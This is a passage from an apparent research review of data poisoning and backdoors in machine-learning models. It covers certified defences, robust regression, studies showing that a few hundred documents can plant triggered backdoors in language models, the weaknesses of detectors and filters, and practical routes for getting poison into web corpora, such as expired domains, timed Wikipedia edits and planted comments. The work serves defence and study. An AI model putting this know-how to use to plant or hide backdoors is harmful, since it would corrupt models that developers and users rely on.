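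On CIFAR-10, this method certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the training set, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that voting had certified none beyond 500. They also used the exact calculation to improve voting. In the earlier example, ten networks had to switch from deer to truck. If each switch takes five changed labels, the attacker must change 50, so the prediction is certified against 49 changed labels instead of nine.

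With this improvement, fewer voters can be better than many. In one CIFAR-10 test, ten voters gave a median certificate of 219 changed labels and 1,000 voters gave 173. On MNIST, 12 voters gave 356 and 1,200 gave 82. A single model trained on all the data often did even better. These figures compare voters of the same type. The CIFAR-10 figure of 219 is well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi obtained with other voters.

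The certified CIFAR-10 model is much simpler than the networks people normally use. It has one hidden layer without a non-linear activation, and its inputs are features that another network learned from images assumed to be clean. So the result for 1,000 changed labels is weak evidence about an ordinary network trained on raw pixels.

The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The output of a network whose narrowest layer has width h can differ from the SVM's by up to an unspecified constant times ln h/√h, which is about 0.22 for a width of 1,000 and 0.09 for 10,000. This bound also assumes that the network trains in the lazy regime. In Hayase and Oh's experiments, poisons designed on the NTK of an infinitely wide network barely beat random ones against a real network, so a certificate from that kernel may not hold for a network that learns features.

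| Certificate | What the attacker may change | Model | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi, general | Any samples, by adding or removing them | Any network type, in a group of voters | Median of 9 changes on CIFAR-10 |
| Levine and Feizi, labels | Labels only | Voters that share features learned from trusted images | Median of 392 labels on CIFAR-10 |
| Gosch and colleagues | Features, within a limit, and the test input | Very wide networks and SVMs | A few hundred labelled points |
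| Mohgaonkar and colleagues | Labels only | Very wide networks with a strong penalty on weights | Some images up to 1,000 labels on CIFAR-10 |

### Robust kernel regression

Robust statistics limits how much any single label can affect a prediction. In *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack*, Zhao and Wan (2023) study an attacker who knows the true function, the data and the algorithm, and can change the labels of up to q of the N training points to any numbers, but cannot change the inputs. Ordinary kernel regression here predicts a weighted average of the labels within a distance h of the test point, so one extreme label can ruin the prediction.

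Their first estimator replaces squared error with the Huber loss, which is u² for errors u up to a threshold T and grows linearly beyond it. If five equally weighted labels are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 100, their average is 20, but the Huber estimate with T = 1 is 0.25, and it would still be 0.25 if the fifth label were a million. If three of the five labels are 100, the estimate is 99.3. The method therefore tolerates poisons as long as they carry less than half the weight around each test point. Poisons that are a small share of the whole dataset can still exceed that limit if they are concentrated in one place.

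One example has 10,000 points on a line from 0 to 1, with h = 0.05, so about 1,000 points influence each prediction. When the attacker changed 500 labels, half around 0.25 and half around 0.75, the Huber estimate stayed close to the true curve. When the attacker changed 2,000 labels around the same two points, the estimate had large spikes there.

Zhao and Wan remove such spikes by replacing the estimate with the nearest function, measured by total absolute difference, that never rises or falls faster than some rate L. They assume that the true function obeys this limit. A tall, narrow spike breaks it, so the correction flattens the spike using the estimates on either side. In the same example, the corrected curve was accurate even with 2,000 changed labels, or 20% of the data.

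They prove that no method can reduce the average squared error, in the worst case, below roughly

(q/N)^((d+2)/(d+1)) + N^(−2/(d+2)),

where d is the number of input dimensions. The second term is the usual error of learning from N clean points, and the first is the price of poisoning. The corrected estimator reaches this limit up to constants and logarithms. The Huber estimator alone does so only while q is small. In one dimension, that means up to about √N/ln N poisons, or roughly 11 of 10,000, although the constant is unknown and the example above shows that it can give useful answers with many more.

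In one- and two-dimensional simulations, the corrected estimator did well whether the attacker changed labels at random or concentrated the changes in two places. Two older robust methods did worse. Taking the median of regressions on 20 separate groups of samples hardly improved on ordinary kernel regression, because random poisons reached every group. Discarding the most extreme labels failed when the poisons were concentrated.

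These guarantees are too weak to be useful for images. With 50,000 training points and 3,072 dimensions, the second term of the error bound is 0.993, so the bound is almost uninformative even without poison. Zhao and Wan designed the method for low dimensions, and the correction becomes slow to compute as the dimension grows.

Backdoors also break the theorem's assumption that clean data are reasonably dense everywhere the model might need to predict. A trigger moves inputs to places with few or no clean points, where the poisons can easily be the majority. The Huber loss then fails, and only the limit L on the slope can help. If the trigger moves an input a short distance t from clean data, the function can change by only about L·t, which may be too little to alter the class. A strong trigger moves the input far enough to change the prediction without exceeding the limit.

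## Evidence from language models and real training data

Most of the experiments so far used small image collections that the researchers assembled themselves. Developers of large language models train on billions of tokens from the web, where anyone can publish. Whether the findings apply to language models depends on how much poisoned data an attack needs at that scale and whether an attacker can get it into the training set.

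### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each model saw about 20 tokens per weight, so the corpora ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount of text, and they ran every configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

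Each poisoned document was ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

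The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the same 250 poisoned documents were enough for both. They contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the number of poisoned documents stays constant as the clean text grows, the poison fraction shrinks in inverse proportion. The scaling law of Seddik and Seddik partly explains this.

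Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour by resuming the training of Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion weights. The backdoor made it switch from English to German after the trigger. For language models, ASR is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour. Runs with poison fractions from 0.1% to 5% reached similar ASRs after training on the same number of poisoned samples. In another test, they resumed training from early, middle and late points in Pythia's original run, and each time the backdoor worked after about four batches of pure poison, or roughly 4,000 samples at 1,024 per batch. Poisons work less efficiently when they fill whole batches, so this number isn't directly comparable with 250. Still, it suggests that 250 applies only to one behaviour and one way of mixing the data, and that other backdoors may need a different number of poisoned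 samples.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the later, shorter stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The formula they fitted to these runs gives an ASR of 80% at about 30 poisons in a dataset of 1,000 samples and 34 in one of 100,000, although they warn that other formulas would fit too. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, and its ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisons at every dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 samples, the number of poisons needed ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest.

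Further clean training weakened these backdoors. When all the poisons came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the ASR fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean samples. Souly and colleagues also simulated safety training by teaching the language-switching models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such samples cut the ASR of GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut Pythia's to almost zero. These samples directly opposed the planted behaviour, but a real defender wouldn't know what that behaviour was.

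Souly and colleagues did not test models with more than 13 billion weights, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives realistic safety training. They also leave open whether more complex behaviours, such as an AI agent that acts maliciously only in certain situations, need more poisoned data.

### Later evidence on the constant count

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, but experiments from 2026 offer indirect support. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text that contained a little praise for one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. They used no trigger, so they planted a preference rather than a backdoor. They report the poison as a share of tokens, which can be converted to a count because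 each model saw about 40 tokens per weight.

| Model's weights | Poison fraction of all tokens | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The shift is the percentage-point change in how often the model prefers the favoured company, compared with a clean model of the same size. In some pairs of models, similar counts of poisoned tokens gave similar shifts even when the fractions differed tenfold. Other pairs match less well. With 0.5 to 0.6 million poisoned tokens, the shift was 11.2 points in the largest model and 16.0 in a model with 150 million weights.

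When Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean instructions, most of the effect disappeared, especially in the larger models. At the highest poison fraction, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. According to Souly and colleagues, however, earlier work on backdoors that researchers planted after pretraining found that larger models kept their backdoors more often. How persistence changes with model size is therefore unsettled.

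The fraction still matters for an attacker who wants to damage the whole model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on partly corrupted text and measured perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison fraction and a is a non-integer exponent that changed with model size and training time. They prove that if the training loss depends smoothly on ε, a should normally be 2, because a small ε moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε, and near its minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. They suggest that fractional exponents arise because rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information, so a model that learns from them is also more exposed to poison.

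This result is compatible with backdoors needing a constant number of poisoned examples. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to counteract the behaviour that the poisons attach to the trigger. Poison meant to degrade the model on all inputs has to outweigh the effect of the clean text on all of them.

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) asked a language model, Qwen3-8B, to continue lists of numbers. When a prompt contained the name Michael, they also told the model to answer only in German, though the lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for other names or for no name, the new copy gave German answers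 to 72% of the questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They also found the effect in a small image classifier. After they put a white patch on 500 handwritten digits and labelled them "7", the classifier called 9.8% of patched test digits "7". Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression. Suppose ten poisons have a task feature of 1, a trigger feature of 0.5 and the label 1. Training on them alone with a penalty of c = 1 puts most of the weight on the task feature, and the trigger adds only 0.19 to the prediction on an unrelated input. Adding 100 clean samples with the same task feature, no trigger and the label 0 raises the trigger's contribution to 0.69, because the task feature alone no longer predicts the label.

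Diluted poisons still had to be numerous enough to work. In a test that planted a 19th-century persona, 600 poisons produced it in 77% of responses to prompts with the trigger, while 100 poisons in a training set of the same size produced it in 8%. For every poison, the fine-tuning sets of Souly and colleagues also included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, which provided useful contrast. Clarke and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, on models with at most 8 billion weights, but their work exposes a weakness in auditing data one batch at a time. A developer who trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone may see no effect from poisons that would work in the full dataset.

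### What a shrinking fraction does to detectors

The spectral signatures guarantee requires a separation of σ√(6/ε), which is about 8σ for 500 poisons in one CIFAR-10 class. A pretraining corpus has no classes, so ε is the poisoned share of the whole corpus unless the defender finds another way to divide it. If clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the 250 poisoned documents used by Souly and colleagues require a separation of about 410σ in the smallest model's corpus and 1,900σ in the largest model's.

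The guarantees also require enough samples, and more clean data doesn't help. Write m for the number of poisons and n for the number of documents, so that ε = m/n. The spectral signatures guarantee needs n to be of the order of d·log(n)/ε, where d is the length of a representation, and the robust estimator in SPECTRE needs d²/ε². Substituting m/n for ε and solving for m gives, up to constants,

spectral signatures: m ≥ d·log n

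SPECTRE: m ≥ d·√n.

The first condition gets slightly harder to meet as the corpus grows, and the second gets ten times harder for every hundredfold increase. With d = 50 and the 155 million documents that would fill the largest corpus, SPECTRE's condition requires about 600,000 poisons, while 250 are enough for the attack. SPECTRE worked on CIFAR-10 with far fewer samples than its theorem requires, so it could still work here, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

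False alarms are a smaller problem. In one test, TellTale, the detector that follows each sample's loss, flagged 0.61% of clean images. The same rate on 155 million documents would discard about 940,000 clean ones, a small loss for a developer. If the discarded documents also included 150 of the 250 poisons, the remaining 100 would be too few to implant the gibberish backdoor. Ranking the poisons in the top 1% is the difficult part, and an attacker can respond by publishing more of them.

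Voting certificates, by contrast, benefit from a larger corpus, because they limit the number of changed samples and not their share. By Levine and Feizi's argument, certifying an answer against 250 added documents takes more than 500 separately trained models. Each would receive about 520 million tokens of the 260-billion-token corpus, and more as the corpus grows, but would still be much weaker than one model trained on everything.

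### Filters on language-model training data

Researchers have tried representation-based filters on fine-tuning data, where poison fractions are much higher. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, tested several filters on question-and-answer data for Llama-2-7B, with 10% of the training set poisoned in the main experiments. Their own method examines each sample separately. It computes the gradient of the sample's loss with respect to the model's last layer and checks how evenly the gradient's strength is spread over different directions. Poisoned samples tended to have a more even spread.

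This filter found every poison in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the attack success rate after retraining was 0%. On the WebQA dataset, however, its F1 score was about 71%, and roughly 45% of the samples it flagged were clean. CUBE, an older method that clusters the model's internal representations, also found all the poisons on this dataset, but only about a third of the samples it flagged were poisons. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (2024) reports that in code models with 350 million weights, spectral signatures removed over half of the poisons for most attacks when the defender discarded 2% of the data, though clean and poisoned samples did not separate clearly.

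Zhao and colleagues tested poison fractions from 1% to 90%, and even the lowest is thousands of times higher than the fraction in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. The method normally sets its threshold at the dip between two peaks in the distribution of scores. With 250 poisons among 155 million documents, the second peak would not be visible, so the method would need a fixed threshold. All four attacks also ended the answers with the same sentence containing a malicious link, so the filter may be detecting that unusual ending, and a backdoor with more natural output might be harder to find. Nobody appears to have published a test of a representation-based filter on a pretraining corpus with only a few hundred poisons.

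Developers already filter pretraining data to remove spam, foreign languages and poor writing. Graf and colleagues passed web pages with planted comments through a set of these filters, which kept 5.5% of them. The filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments, so most pages failed for reasons unrelated to the poison. Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish attacks like the one Souly and colleagues used, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived.

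### Access to real corpora

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that some of the listed domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and replace the images, though not the captions. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of the images in each of ten datasets, and at least 0.79% in the most vulnerable one. The shares were generally larger in older datasets. They also described an attack on datasets built from snapshots of Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time a malicious edit to be captured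 before it is reverted.

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of every image so that users can reject any file that has changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted this check, and Carlini and colleagues added support for it to the most popular download tool. The check also rejects images that have only been resized or compressed. It does not protect against poison that was already online when the maintainer compiled the list of images.

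LAION-5B was changed for a different reason. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), its developers withdrew it in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material, and reissued it in August 2024 without the links to that material. Its successor, CommonPool, is still a list of web addresses. The *Public Domain 12M* (2024) dataset stores the images themselves, which prevents later replacement, but this is possible only because the images are in the public domain.

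An attacker can put text on a website they don't own by posting a comment. Graf and colleagues examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives an estimated 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. At that rate, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the data. Text in advertisements did not reach the corpus, because the archive stores pages before the advertisements load.

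The estimate of 190,000 relies on generous assumptions. Graf and colleagues deliberately posted nothing on real sites, many of which may block automated comments. They also took the threshold of 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues, whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while the planted comments averaged 37.5 words. Nobody has shown that 250 comments that short would plant a backdoor.

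### Reported cases and undetected backdoors

There appears to be no confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of poisoned training data changing the behaviour of a deployed model. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues also knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. The public reports describe laboratory demonstrations, attempts with no known effect, and suspicions.

ScienceAlert's *'Poisoned' AI Could Be The Future of Digital Security Risks* describes a January 2025 demonstration in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a training set's tokens with medical misinformation, and the resulting models repeated harmful errors more often. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* covers people who publish misleading text and artists who alter their images, hoping to spoil future models. It gives no evidence that either group has affected a commercial system.

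The strongest suspected case of poisoning involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* reports that its operators tried to make AI models repeat propaganda and that popular chatbots cite its domains. But a chatbot can cite a page it has just found through a web search, so the citations don't show that the network's text changed any model during training. The same article overstates the result of Souly and colleagues, claiming that 250 documents can backdoor a model "of any size".

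The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence against backdoors, because attackers design them to go unnoticed. After Souly and colleagues planted the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, none of its scores on eight standard benchmarks changed by more than one percentage point. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, and 5% of backdoors are discovered within a year. A year without any report then lowers the chance only to 9.5%. If 90% were discovered, it would fall to 1.1%. The absence of reports is therefore stronger evidence against indiscriminate poisoning, which visibly degrades a model, and against backdoors that attackers use often, since each use can attract attention. It is very weak evidence against a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

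When a filter finds nothing, the result is also ambiguous, because the corpus may be clean or the filter may have missed an attack. A developer can estimate how much a filter misses by planting harmless poisons with known triggers and counting how many it catches, but the estimate applies only to triggers similar to the planted ones.
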